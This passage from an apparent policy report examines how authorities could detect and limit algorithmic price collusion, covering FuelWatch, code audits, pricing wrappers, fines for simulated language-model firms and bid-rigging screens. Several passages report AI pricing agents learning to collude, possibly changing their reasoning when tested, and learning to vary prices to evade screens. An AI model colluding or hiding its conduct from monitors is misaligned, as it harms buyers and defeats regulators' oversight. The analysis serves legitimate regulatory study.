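Western Australia's scheme, FuelWatch, is much closer to MacKay and Weinstein's timing rule. Each station must submit its price for the next day by 2 p.m., before it can see what its rivals have submitted. The price takes effect at 6 a.m. and stays fixed for 24 hours. The government publishes all the prices the afternoon before, so drivers can decide whether to fill up today or tomorrow.

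In 2007 Australia's competition authority compared petrol prices in Perth, the state capital, with those in the large eastern cities before and after the scheme began. It estimated that Perth's prices had fallen by about 2 cents a litre relative to the others, though some economists disputed its statistical method.

Later events in Perth were less encouraging. In *Learning to Coordinate*, David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos (2019) used FuelWatch's records of every station's daily price from 2001 to 2015. They found that BP, the price leader, experimented with the timing and size of its price changes until its main rivals followed a common pattern. Around 2010 the large chains began to raise their prices every Thursday and then cut them by about 2 cents a litre a day until the next increase. Competition weakened and margins grew. The study shows that firms can learn to coordinate even when each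 sets one price a day without seeing its rivals' new prices. Because it has no comparison city, it does not show that FuelWatch caused the coordination or that prices would have been lower without it.

FuelWatch may even have helped the chains coordinate. A station that raised its price alone had to keep it there for a day, which made the increase a costly and therefore believable signal. The published records also let each chain check what the others had done, much as the Danish concrete producers could.

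A daily limit would not stop this, because delaying retaliation by one day barely weakens the threat. In the earlier two-seller example, at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, an authority would have to freeze prices for about ten years at a time for seller 2 to gain by undercutting the joint-profit prices.

### The cost of slower prices

Fixed prices become wrong when costs or demand change, though small changes do little harm. In Brown and MacKay's example, if both sellers charge 1 and one seller's unit cost rises from 0 to 0.20, its best price becomes 1.10. It would earn 0.81 at that price and 0.80 by staying at 1. But if its cost rises to 1, staying at 1 earns the seller nothing, while charging 1.50 would earn it 0.25. Sellers that expect large changes may add a safety margin to their prices, which raises prices on ordinary days.

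A ban on all price changes within the day would also block useful cuts, such as a supermarket's evening discount on food about to expire. An electricity battery operator that had to offer the same price all day might sell its stored energy before the evening peak, when the grid needs it most. The German law lets the government suspend the noon rule, but only with the consent of both chambers of parliament, which may take too long in a sudden shortage.

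### Agents that negotiate or bid

A timing rule suits petrol because each station displays one price to everyone. A negotiating AI agent may make a different offer to each buyer and revise it several times a minute. A limit of one price a day would end the negotiation after the first offer. An authority could instead require the agent's instructions, including the lowest price it may accept, to stay the same for a day. But the authority would need access to those instructions, and the agent could still react to rivals while following them.

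A ban on using rivals' prices suits negotiation even less. A buyer often gets a discount by mentioning a cheaper offer from another seller. If the seller's agent had to ignore that offer, the buyer would lose a good way to make sellers compete.

A timing rule would add little in sealed-bid auctions, because bidders already commit to their bids without seeing rivals' bids. Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs still learned to bid low in such auctions. The pricing agents tested by Calvano and colleagues, Fish and colleagues, and Lee also set prices simultaneously and equally often, so differences in speed cannot explain their high prices.

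Online retail is a better candidate, because prices are public and sellers reprice at very different speeds. An authority could try limiting price changes for some types of product to the same hour each day, and leave similar products unregulated. The unregulated products would provide the comparison group that the German evaluation lacked, and the trial would show whether prices fall by close to the 5 per cent in Brown and MacKay's simulation.

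## Can an algorithm be checked before use and kept within limits while it trades?

Timing rules restrict when a program may change its price, but not how it chooses the new one. An authority could instead check the program before a firm uses it, as Harrington's ban on collusive pricing algorithms would require. It could also require a second program that corrects the first one's prices during trading, or penalise firms automatically when their results look collusive.

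### Reading the code

Simple programs can be checked without running them. Harrington notes that an inspector who has a Q-learning program's table can write out its whole pricing rule by finding the highest entry in each row. In the market that Calvano and colleagues studied, the table has 225 rows. A computer could check every row against a requirement, such as never responding to a rival's price cut by charging less than the best reply. This is a small example of formal verification, proving that a program meets a requirement for every possible input.

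The work of checking a program grows quickly with the amount of information it uses. A table listing every possible price history over 100 periods, the number that Fish and colleagues' agents saw, would need about 10²³⁵ rows. Neural networks don't store such a table, but an inspector can't read the pricing rule from their code. Some requirements are still easy to check, such as a rule that a network never receives certain data, and RealPage's monitor can make checks of this kind.

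With a language model, the inspector could read the firm's instructions and the reasoning the model writes before it sets a price. The instructions may look harmless even if they lead to high prices. Fish and colleagues' agents reached high prices when told only to maximise long-run profit and to do nothing that would undermine that profit. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) argues that monitoring the written reasoning cannot detect collusion either, and suggests testing how the agent responds to hypothetical actions by competitors.

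### Running the program on test inputs

Harrington proposes a similar test for pricing algorithms in general, using invented market data. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so he suggests changing only rivals' prices and repeating this for a representative sample of cost and demand conditions.

In the two-seller example, the inspector might feed seller 1's program a price cut by seller 2 from 0.66 to 0.55. A program that plays its best reply would lower its own price from 0.52 to 0.50, while one that dropped from 0.60 to 0.40 would give up current profit, which looks like punishment. The inspector should also test price increases. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's programs cut their prices after most increases as well as most cuts, so a test limited to cuts would have made nearly all of them appear to punish deliberately.

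Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, test both sellers' programs together, with learning switched off. They begin with a market with three possible prices, so there are nine possible pairs of last prices. For each pair, the inspector records what both programs would charge next and draws an arrow to the new pair. If both programs always charge the low price, every arrow leads straight to the low-price pair. In a typical collusive map, seven of the nine pairs lead first to the low-price pair, which serves as the punishment, and then back to the high prices.

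The inspector can measure how many routes pass through a single bottleneck without knowing costs, demand or even which prices are high. Eschenbaum and Meylahn calculated this and other measures for 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs in the 15-price market. The three best measures had correlations between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value with the sellers' excess profits, so each accounts for at most 45 per cent of the variation in those profits. These measures could help an authority choose which programs to investigate, but they are too imprecise for an automatic ban.

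The method also misses high prices sustained by permanent punishment. The three-price market has 101 possible equilibria, and 28 of them look competitive on the largest connected part of the map. In 27 of those 28, high prices could still last if the programs started with them, because any undercutting would end them permanently. Since no route leads back to the high prices, they appear on a separate part of the map that the measures don't cover.

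### What tests can miss

If a program punishes rivals in 1 per cent of possible situations, 300 randomly chosen tests have about a 5 per cent chance of missing it. If it does so in one situation in a million, they will almost certainly miss it. Taking test inputs from the firm's trading records would not solve this, because when the threat of punishment works, the program seldom has to carry it out, so the records would contain few of the situations that trigger it.

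A program can also change after it passes a test. An authority could require firms to switch off learning between tests, but the software would then adapt more slowly to new costs and demand. A program that uses a language model may change even with learning switched off, if the supplier updates the model.

The result of a test also depends on the rival. Eschenbaum and Meylahn's programs stopped colluding when they met new rivals, as did the programs in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's rematches. An inspector who tested each program against a standard opponent could therefore approve two programs that collude with each other. To avoid this, the inspector would need the programs of all the main competitors and would have to repeat the test whenever one of them changed its software. *Faithful yet Collusive* adds that an agent may change its reasoning if it detects that it is being tested.

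An authority could avoid much of this testing by approving only programs that set prices without regard to competitors. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues consider this far too limiting, because such programs could not react to market conditions. The rule would also permit the fixed pricing pattern that kept prices high in their model.

### Does computability theory rule out these checks?

Gata (2019) argues in *Controlling Algorithmic Collusion*, a working paper from the Portuguese research centre CICEE, that no program can decide correctly, for every set of pricing algorithms, whether to prohibit them. Gata, an adviser at Portugal's competition authority who was writing in a personal capacity, bases this on Rice's theorem, proved in 1953. According to the theorem, if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no program can decide correctly, for every possible program,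 whether it has that property.

No checker can always tell whether pricing software will ever start punishing rivals. For any program X, we could write pricing software that runs one step of X in each period, charges the competitive price until X finishes, and punishes all undercutting from then on. A checker that could tell whether this software ever starts punishing rivals would also tell us whether X ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer that question for every X.

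This rules out a perfect checker for all software, but an imperfect one could still be useful. Gata acknowledges that a checker may work for particular algorithms, and that companies routinely test software despite the same limits. An authority could also approve only software it can verify and reject everything else, including pricing software with an unrelated program inside it. That would prohibit some harmless programs, but the authority would not have to answer Turing's question. The theorem does not apply to a pricing rule with a fixed memory and a limited list of prices, because a computer could in principle check every case. The obstacle is then the number of cases, as with the table of 10²³⁵ rows.

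Gata also argues that an authority could not calculate the ratio Harrington uses to compare lists of prohibited algorithms, because no program can decide exactly which algorithms belong on a list. But the authority could estimate the ratio from a sample of simulated algorithms, as Harrington's research programme would. Gata's practical objections are stronger. Firms could replace prohibited algorithms with new ones faster than an authority could review them, and nobody knows how many mistakes the reviews would make.

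### A wrapper around the seller's software

The economists Chassang and Ortner propose that a seller run its software inside a pricing wrapper, a second program that makes the final decision on each price. This would avoid the need to inspect the seller's software.

1. The seller's software recommends a price, using any data it likes.
2. The wrapper compares the recommendation with its record of past recommendations, prices, costs and profits.
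3. It chooses the price to charge, and sometimes experiments to find out what other prices would earn.
4. Over time, it removes the firm's swap regret at each level of cost, as well as any regret from not following the recommendations more often.

If seller 1's software recommends a price of 0.60 and seller 2's recommends 0.66, each wrapper will detect that its seller would earn more at a lower price, 0.52 for seller 1 and 0.56 for seller 2. As both adjust, prices should move towards the benchmark of 0.50 and 0.55. In general, if every seller uses a wrapper, prices approach a correlated equilibrium.

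The wrapper can still use the software's information. In the earlier example, where seller 1 charged some buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, a wrapper could keep the 0.30 price and lower the 0.66 price without learning how the software distinguishes between buyers. If the software's recommendations earn more than any pricing rule that depends only on costs, the wrapper ends up following them most of the time.

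The seller can therefore keep its code, training data and customer information private. It would still have to show that it runs an approved wrapper, that nobody changes the price afterwards and that the costs it enters are correct. Overstated costs would undermine a wrapper just as they would undermine an audit.

Unlike a test before use, a wrapper keeps working when the seller's software learns or a competitor installs something new. But the guarantee applies only in the long run, and Chassang and Ortner leave open how long this would take in a realistic market. The seller also loses money on the experiments and could no longer give up profit today for a later benefit.

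Letting the wrapper count future benefits would create a loophole. Suppose a firm programs its software to keep prices high as long as its market share does not fall. The firm may have good reasons to value market share, but the software will start a price war when a rival undercuts it. Chassang and Ortner do not yet have a general way to allow legitimate planning without also allowing this kind of retaliation. Like the regret audit, the rule would have to cover every important seller.

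### Automatic fines for simulated firms

An authority could publish rules about market outcomes and fine firms that break them, instead of correcting prices. *Institutional AI* tested this on language models in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on total output. Two firms could each make two products, and each firm had a cost advantage in one of them. Lin and colleagues' agents had divided the products between themselves in this kind of market.

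The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. The firms could not send each other messages. The experimenters ran each pair 15 times under each of three conditions, or 90 runs per condition:

- no governance;
- a written prohibition in the prompt, which banned coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production to raise prices;
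- a public rule graph, which set out each firm's possible legal states, such as "warning" or "fined", and what would move it from one to another.

Under the rule graph, one program checked the firms' output against fixed thresholds and another imposed penalties. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension. It could regain good standing by changing its behaviour. The system recorded every step in a log that nobody could alter, and sent both firms their legal status each round.

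The outcome measure was a collusion score from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). It rose when each firm specialised in one product, or one firm dominated a product, more than the competitive benchmark predicts.

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Rule graph with fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with a score of 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with a score of 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
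| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The rule graph lowered the average score for all six pairs. The written prohibition had little effect overall, and the score for two GPT-5 Mini firms rose from 2.93 to 3.60. An authority should therefore not accept an instruction against collusion as proof of compliance, although other wording might work better.

The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and acted in 81 of the 90 runs. The fines were large compared with the gains from collusion. With the costs and demand that Lin and colleagues used, each firm earns about 1,444 per round under competition and 1,800 if they collude by each taking over one product. The lowest fine would cost a colluding firm 630, more than the extra 356 it earns, but the authority would have to impose it in over 56 per cent of rounds to make collusion unprofitable, and would need higher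 fines if it detected collusion less often than that.

The collusion score measures how the firms divided the market, not what buyers paid. Under competition, both products in Lin and colleagues' market would sell for about 63. If each firm made 36 units of the product it makes more cheaply and 24 of the other, both would sell for 70, the same price as if each firm had a monopoly on the product it makes more cheaply. Each firm would earn a profit of 1,560, but the score would be 0. Profits did fall under the rule graph, but partly because of the fines.

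The programs also penalised firms for the same specialisation and concentration that the score measures, and the notices told firms to diversify. The firms may have responded to this advice as well as to the fines. To separate the two effects, the experimenters would have needed a condition with the same notices but no fines.

A real authority would know much less than the simulated one, which saw every firm's output without error. The experimenters knew costs and demand, so they could calculate the benchmark and use it to set the thresholds. The first penalty took effect around the fifth round on average, without a hearing or an appeal. Real firms may also specialise for good reasons, such as lower costs, and the experiment did not measure how often the rules would penalise firms that were competing. The experiment shows that penalties can change how these models behave even when nobody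 understands their reasoning, but not that an authority could identify the right firms to penalise.

### Could marketplaces apply the limits?

An online marketplace has some of the simulated authority's advantages, because it sees every offer on its site and controls which ones customers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) examines two rules for choosing which sellers to show. The simpler rule shows customers only the sellers with lower prices, and the other also takes past prices into account.

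Neither rule requires much information, and in theory both can benefit buyers greatly even when sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude. But in simulations with pricing algorithms, Johnson and colleagues found that the gains may depend on using past behaviour and treating sellers unequally. Under a simple rule, programs can take turns being the cheapest seller and share the profits over time, and rules that depend on past behaviour disrupt this turn-taking.

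For example, a marketplace could reward the first seller to cut its price by keeping it in the top position. In the earlier example with identical products, a seller could earn almost 600 once by undercutting, compared with 300 per period from colluding. If the marketplace kept sending customers to that seller for as long as it kept its reduced price, the seller would earn almost 600 every period. The threat of retaliation would then no longer deter undercutting, however patient the sellers were. However, the marketplace would sometimes have to hide a rival's cheaper offer, and showing fewer sellers reduces choice when their products differ.

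Whether a marketplace would want such a rule depends partly on its fees. In the two-seller example with different products, about 73 of every 100 buyers make a purchase at competitive prices and 60 at the joint-profit prices. A marketplace that charges a fixed fee per sale would lose about a sixth of its income if the sellers colluded. But the sellers' combined revenue is about 0.38 per buyer in both cases, so a marketplace that takes a percentage of revenue would gain almost nothing by stopping them. Johnson and colleagues mainly model fixed fees, but they consider a share of revenue in their *Supplement to "Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms"* (2023).

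*Optimal Recommendation System with Competing Sellers* (FREE Policy Briefs, 2021) points out that a percentage commission can tempt a marketplace to recommend the most expensive of several similar products, although the marketplace may then lose dissatisfied customers. In a model by Eisfeld (2025), a marketplace can encourage collusion by raising its fee, because a higher fee makes undercutting less attractive. The model assumes that the marketplace cannot adjust its fees freely.

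Rules that lower prices on one site may also weaken competition elsewhere. *Ranking algorithms, learning, and pricing* (Bar-Isaac and Shelegia, 2025) shows that a ranking based on past sales can have the same effect as a price parity clause, a contract term that stops a seller from charging less outside the marketplace. A seller that discounts on its own website loses sales on the marketplace and so falls in its ranking. An authority that relied on marketplaces to discipline pricing software would therefore have to check their ranking programs too.

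## Can authorities see from market data that agents have left the region?

An authority that can neither inspect pricing software nor run a marketplace can still study the prices the software produces. Cartel investigators already study prices with screens, statistical tests that flag markets for investigation but do not prove an offence. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) reports that authorities in Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have used them. Most of these screens test for human cartels in public procurement, where firms bid for a government contract and the lowest bid wins.

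### What screens look for

Cartels often keep prices unusually stable, because members find it hard to agree on each change and do not want to alarm customers. In a tender, the corresponding sign is closely bunched bids. Investigators can measure this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the bids divided by their mean.

Members of other cartels choose a winner in advance, and the rest submit cover bids, which are deliberately too high to win. The difference between the two lowest bids, divided by the standard deviation of the losing bids, is then unusually large. *On suspicious tracks* (2023), a study of Swiss railway contracts, builds its screens from quantities like this. Three invented tenders show how the two measures differ.

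| Bids | Coefficient of variation | Gap relative to the spread of losing bids |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 106, 113, 121 | 8.2% | 0.8 |
| 100, 101, 102, 103 | 1.3% | 1.0 |
| 100, 108, 109, 110 | 4.3% | 8.0 |

The first measure flags the second tender, and the gap measure flags the third. Either pattern can also have an innocent explanation, since firms with nearly identical costs will submit nearly identical bids, and one firm may be much cheaper than the rest.

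Bids that move together are another warning sign. The investigator estimates how each firm's bids depend on known costs, such as the distance to the building site, and then checks whether the unexplained parts rise and fall together. They may also do so when the firms are competing, if the firms all know about a cost that the investigator cannot see, such as difficult soil.

Stable prices are a weaker sign of collusion when software sets them. Competing programs with constant costs may settle on a price and never change it. Lee's four GPT sellers charged an average price far above the joint-profit level, but their prices never settled, so a screen for stable prices would have missed them. *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic "Collusion"* (Nazzini and Henderson, 2024) describes a study of Bol.com, a Dutch and Belgian marketplace, which found a pattern of prices shooting up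 and then drifting down 11 per cent of the time. The researchers suspected collusion, but simple repricing software that undercuts rivals all day and resets its price overnight produces the same pattern.

### Bid rotation

Some cartels take turns winning. Suppose two builders each bid either 90 or 100 for a series of contracts, and each bids 90 about half the time, in no visible order. If they decide independently, both will bid 90 on about a quarter of the contracts and both will bid 100 on another quarter. If they secretly follow a random list of whose turn it is, exactly one of them will bid 90 on each contract. Each builder's bids, viewed alone, look the same in both cases. An investigator who compares the two builders' bids will see the difference quickly, because independent bidders would produce ten contracts in a row with exactly one bid of 90 only about once in 1,000 attempts.

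An authority therefore cannot enforce a limit on joint behaviour by looking at each firm's bids separately. Here, even a regret audit, which judges one firm at a time, would need the rival's bids to work out which contracts the firm could have won.

Rotation can also happen under competition. A builder that has just won a large contract may be short of workers, which raises its costs and makes it less likely to win the next one. Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*, distinguish this from collusion by looking only at tenders in which the two lowest bids were almost equal. If the firms were competing, which of them won was nearly random, so narrow winners and narrow losers should be alike on average, including in how much work they have recently won.

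*Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) describes how the test performed on auctions to supply milk to schools in Ohio, where dairies around Cincinnati colluded in the 1980s. The dairies had agreed that each would keep the school districts it already supplied. Around Cincinnati, roughly 80 per cent of narrow winners were existing suppliers, compared with about 20 per cent of narrow losers. Elsewhere in Ohio, existing suppliers also won more often, but they made up around half of both narrow winners and narrow losers.

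A related test uses Japanese auctions in which firms must bid again if nobody meets the buyer's secret maximum price. The lowest bidder in the first round was also the lowest in the second more than 95 per cent of the time, even when the first bids had been almost tied. The firms in second and third place changed order about half the time. Chassang and Kawai conclude that the lowest bidder was the chosen winner and that the other two were not trying to win.

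### The missing bids in Japan

Governments often publish every bid, so procurement is a good place to test for competition without knowing firms' costs. In *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021) examined about 7,100 public works contracts that 14 Japanese municipalities auctioned between 2004 and 2018, and about 78,000 that the national infrastructure ministry auctioned between 2001 and 2006. For each bid, they calculated the distance to the lowest rival bid as a percentage of the reserve price, the most the buyer would pay. In the municipal auctions, half of the losing bids were within 2 percentage points of the winning bid, but very few were almost equal to it.

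Competitive bidders would not leave this gap. Write D(b) for a firm's chance of winning with a bid b, and c for its cost. If the firm is competing, a higher bid b′ must not pay better:

(b − c) × D(b) ≥ (b′ − c) × D(b′)

Costs cannot be negative, and a higher bid b′ cannot win more often than b, so b × D(b) ≥ b′ × D(b′) whatever the firm's cost. A competitive firm that wins 100 contracts would therefore lose at least one of them if it raised all its bids by slightly more than 1 per cent. When there are no losing bids just above the winning ones, the firm could raise its bids a little without losing any contracts.

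Bids in the city of Tsuchiura, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion, illustrate the test. If bidders had raised their bids by 0.08 per cent, they would have won almost as many contracts. If they had cut them by 2 per cent, their average chance of winning would have risen from 22.6 to 66.2 per cent. A firm with those chances would find the cut unattractive only if its costs were at least 97 per cent of its bid. But a firm with such high costs has even more reason to raise its bid, since it would give up very little profit on any contract it lost.

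Chassang and colleagues combine the two checks to calculate the largest share of bids that could have been competitive. If firms add at least 2.5 per cent to their costs, that share is 40 per cent in Tsuchiura, at a 95 per cent confidence level. Competition cannot explain the remaining bids, whatever the firms knew about one another.

The results for individual firms are less dramatic. The test found some non-competitive bids from 18 of the 30 most active city firms and 24 of the 30 most active national ones. For the most suspicious national firm, it showed that at least 29 per cent of the bids were not competitive, while the other 71 per cent could have been either competitive or collusive.

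These tests used between 187 and 4,044 auctions per firm, far fewer than the billions of rounds that a regret audit might require. They can use less data because the bids are public, so the researchers can see what any other bid would have won without the firm having to experiment with prices.

The gap also appears where one would expect collusion. After Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of national bidders, the gap disappeared in three. The fourth group, makers of prestressed concrete, denied the charges and seems to have continued colluding for some time. The gap is much smaller among low bids, which a cartel has little reason to make.

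A firm can fail the test without colluding, for instance because it misjudges what its rivals will bid. The test also cannot distinguish tacit collusion from an explicit agreement. This limits its use in a cartel case, but matters less for a best-choice rule, which, like the test, concerns only whether each bid was the firm's best reply to the others. The test assumes that winning a contract does not affect the firm's later costs. Chassang and colleagues argue that a full order book would not explain the missing bids, because it gives a firm another reason to bid higher.

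### Machine learning and its error rates

A program can learn to combine many screens if investigators give it examples of collusive and competitive tenders. Swiss researchers have such examples because Switzerland's competition authority has convicted several cartels of construction firms. In *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020), Wallimann, Imhof and Huber developed a method for tenders in which some bidders were outside the cartel. An outsider's competitive bid can hide the pattern in the cartel's bids, so the method calculates the screens for every possible group of three or four bids (35 groups for a tender with six bids). It then gives the program summary figures, such as averages, across the groups.

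This raised the share of correct classifications by 5 to 10 percentage points in a simulation based on the Ticino cartel, and by 3 to 7.5 points in data from two other Swiss cartels. Errors fell by 42.6 and 22.2 per cent respectively. These figures imply that the program still misclassified between 7 and 13 per cent of tenders in the simulation, and between 11 and 26 per cent in the other data. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021) classified groups of firms instead of tenders. For cartels without outsiders, it improved on the earlier results by 3 to 7 points.

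Nobody has comparable examples for pricing agents that learned on their own to keep prices high, because no authority had penalised such a case when Brambilla surveyed Europe in 2025. Researchers could train a screen on simulated markets, but a screen trained on one market may perform badly in another, and Nazzini and Henderson stress that the two must be similar.

### Why many alarms will be false

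The share of alarms that are false depends on how common collusion is, so it cannot be worked out from an overall error rate alone. Suppose an authority screens 1,000 markets, 50 of which are collusive. If the screen flags 90 per cent of the collusive markets and 5 per cent of the competitive ones, it flags 45 collusive markets and about 48 competitive ones, so more than half of the alarms are false.

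| | Collusive markets flagged | Competitive markets flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, 5% of markets collusive | 45 of 50 | about 48 of 950 | 49% |
| One screen, 1% of markets collusive | 9 of 10 | about 50 of 990 | 15% |
| Two independent screens, 5% collusive | about 41 of 50 | about 2 of 950 | 94% |

A list that is half right would be a poor basis for automatic fines, but it is a good start for an investigation, since picking markets at random would be right only once in 20 attempts.

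A second screen helps a great deal if its errors differ from those of the first, but it may remove few false alarms if the same hidden cost causes them in both. Ortner and colleagues suggest starting with a simple screen and applying a more demanding test only to the markets it flags.

Continuous monitoring makes the problem worse. If the authority ran its single screen every month, and each month's errors were independent, about 46 per cent of competitive markets, or some 437, would trigger at least one false alarm within a year. To keep the yearly figure at 5 per cent, the authority would have to cut the monthly false-alarm rate to about 0.4 per cent, and the stricter screen would miss more collusion.

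### When firms know about the screen

A badly chosen screen can strengthen a cartel. Ortner and colleagues give the example of a screen that flags sudden changes in the winning bid, which might indicate that a cartel has formed or collapsed. Suppose two firms have no costs and bid repeatedly for a contract worth up to 1, and each values next period's profit at 0.4 of today's. Sharing the contracts at a price of 1 is worth about 0.83 to each firm, while undercutting earns almost 1 immediately, so the firms would compete. But if a price war would trigger an investigation and a large enough fine, neither firm will start one, because the fine provides the punishment for undercutting that the cartel lacked.

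To avoid this, Ortner and colleagues recommend "safe tests". With enough data, a firm that always bids its best reply will almost certainly pass a safe test, whatever its rivals do. A cartel then cannot use the authority to threaten a member that wants to compete. The missing-bids test is safe, and an authority could announce it in advance without helping cartels. But a cartel may learn to pass it, so a lack of alarms would not prove that firms are competing.

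The missing bids may be an adaptation to enforcement. Many authorities look for bids that are suspiciously close together, and a cartel that knows this will tell its members to space out their bids. Ortner and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for the gap in Tsuchiura, though they cite other work suggesting that an intermediary coordinating the bids could also produce it.

Better evidence comes from *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance* (Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2024), in which researchers told some Japanese firms that their bids looked like illegal bid-rigging. Kawai and Nakabayashi found that their test was less able to detect a problem at those firms afterwards. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that the firms were still colluding and were hiding the evidence.

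In Alberta's electricity market, a regulator warned in 2013 that companies seemed to be marking their anonymous bids so that rivals could recognise them. Nazzini and Henderson report that a machine-learning program could identify the bidder 86 per cent of the time. After the warning, companies appeared to randomise the decimals in their prices, and the program's accuracy fell, but it recovered to 82 per cent within three months. An authority can therefore respond to concealment, but it has to keep updating its tools.

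Software could adapt faster than people. The French and German competition authorities warned in 2019 that cartels could program algorithms to create occasional price differences to hide their collusion, as the OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) recounts. A program that learns from its profits might not need such an instruction. If overly stable prices led to fines, it could learn to vary its prices while keeping the average high.

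### What different regulators can see

The data available to regulators vary widely from one market to another.

| | What the authority can see | How it gets the data | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities regulators | Orders, changes and cancellations; in the EU, also which algorithm created an order | Firms and exchanges have a standing duty to record or report them | How the algorithm made its decision |
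| Germany's fuel price unit | Price changes at petrol stations as they happen | Stations have a standing duty to report them | Which software set the price, and each station's costs |
| Most competition authorities | Public prices and, in some countries, procurement bids | They collect public data and request company records case by case | Discounts, sales and costs, until a company supplies them |

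EU rules in force since 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to notify their regulator, and exchanges must make their members label algorithm-generated orders. In the United States, brokers and exchanges report orders in listed shares and options to a central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, so an investigator can follow a series of orders and cancellations without first getting records from each firm.

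Germany's fuel data can reveal a station that breaks the noon rule, but not whether two stations' programs are colluding. Assad, Clark and colleagues had to infer even which stations used pricing software.

Competition authorities have tried to fill the gap by collecting prices from websites. Greece's authority began doing this in 2023, with daily updates for more than 60,000 products. One price a day will miss most of the changes that pricing software makes. In the Bol.com study, a program that visited about every two hours recorded an average of 28 price changes per product per day. A later round, which checked different products about every half hour, recorded 292.

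Procurement screens need less frequent data, but authorities often struggle to get even that. Britain's competition authority released a free bid-rigging tool in 2017, based on little more than 100 tenders. The authority had no central collection of bids to improve it with, and public bodies that used the tool could not share their improvements. It withdrew the tool in January 2020. Denmark's competition authority has developed a similar tool with Spain, Sweden and others, and regards getting data as the biggest obstacle.

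Competition agencies' current projects still focus mainly on procurement. Network Law Review's *Computational Antitrust*, a survey of 25 agencies, reports that Japan's competition authority now looks for bid-rigging with regression discontinuity design, which compares bidders who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. Australia has a set procedure for going from collecting bids to opening an investigation. Some agencies still have no access to bidding data.

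Work on pricing algorithms is at an earlier stage. By July 2025, the OECD had counted only a few cases in the G7 countries, nearly all about familiar problems such as price-fixing agreements and exchanges of information. Authorities were mostly hiring data specialists, publishing studies and talking to companies. Germany's authority began technical talks with businesses about AI in June 2025. Italy's went further in its inquiry into air fares to Sicily and Sardinia, collecting prices from airline websites and using programs that simulated different kinds of customer.

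### What monitoring AI agents would require

To monitor AI agents continuously, an authority would first need to know which prices they set. Trading firms attach codes to their orders, and sellers could do the same with prices. Each code would identify the program, its supplier and the version of any language model it uses. The authority could then check whether prices rose when several sellers adopted the same product, or when a supplier updated its model. Eschenbaum's study of Australian batteries depended on this kind of information, which he had for only part of the market.

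The authority would also need time-stamped prices from all the important sellers in a market, including those where people set the prices. Otherwise it could not see who reacted to whom, or notice that two firms were taking turns. Public prices would not be enough where agents offer personal discounts or negotiate, so sellers there would have to record the offers their agents made and the prices customers paid.

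An authority that had only prices would still have to guess at costs and demand. The Japanese study could avoid estimating costs because the losing bids showed what each firm could have won at a different price. A shop's records contain no losing bids, so an authority would need the shop's sales data and some evidence of its costs, as in a regret audit.

The amount of data would be enormous. A single repricing company recorded 1.3 billion price changes in 577 days, according to Nazzini and Henderson, or about 2.3 million a day. If a screen tested every change and made one mistake in a million, that company's data alone would produce about two false alarms a day. It would be more practical to test each market's prices over several weeks and have sellers keep the detailed records, including the agents' instructions. The authority would request those records only for markets its screens had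 flagged.

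## Who could set a permitted region, and who would bear its mistakes?

An authority needs legal power to make sellers keep such records or to limit how their agents price. Competition authorities can usually act against a firm only after proving an offence, and high prices that separate programs reach on their own are generally not an offence. But several public bodies can set rules for conduct without proving an agreement.

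### Powers to prescribe conduct

| Route | Who decides | What they must show | What they can order | Use on pricing algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulation | A regulator or market operator acting under a statute | That the market needs the rule; no firm has to be at fault | Bid limits, fixed hours for price changes, duties to keep records | Yes: bid limits and Germany's noon rule also cover prices set by software |
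| New statute | A legislature, after which courts apply the law | Nothing about a particular firm until someone alleges a breach | Anything the constitution allows | Yes: California, New York and San Francisco |
| Settlement | The authority and the company, usually with a court's approval | Nothing at trial, because the company accepts the terms | Whatever the company accepts | Yes: RealPage and several landlords |
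| UK market investigation | The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | That some feature of the market harms competition | Changes in conduct across the market, sales of businesses, sometimes price limits | No known case |
| Section 32f of Germany's competition act | The Bundeskartellamt, after a sector inquiry | A significant and continuing disruption of competition that its other powers seem unlikely to cure | Changes in conduct and, as a last resort, break-ups | No known case |

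Sector regulators have the firmest legal basis for setting a permitted region. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves the bid limits of most American electricity market operators. It applies a law that requires wholesale electricity prices to be just and reasonable, whatever the seller intended. Few industries have such a regulator, and online retail has none.

A statute can cover any industry, but legislators must describe the forbidden conduct in advance. South Korea's Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the competition authority could not infer a cartel from an exchange of information alone, according to the OECD secretariat's background note *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026). A 2020 amendment added information exchange to the country's law on collusion. The authority first used the amendment against four banks over confidential loan-to-value information, and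 the banks have appealed. Mexico made a similar change in 2025. It is unclear whether either law would cover programs that only read one another's public prices.

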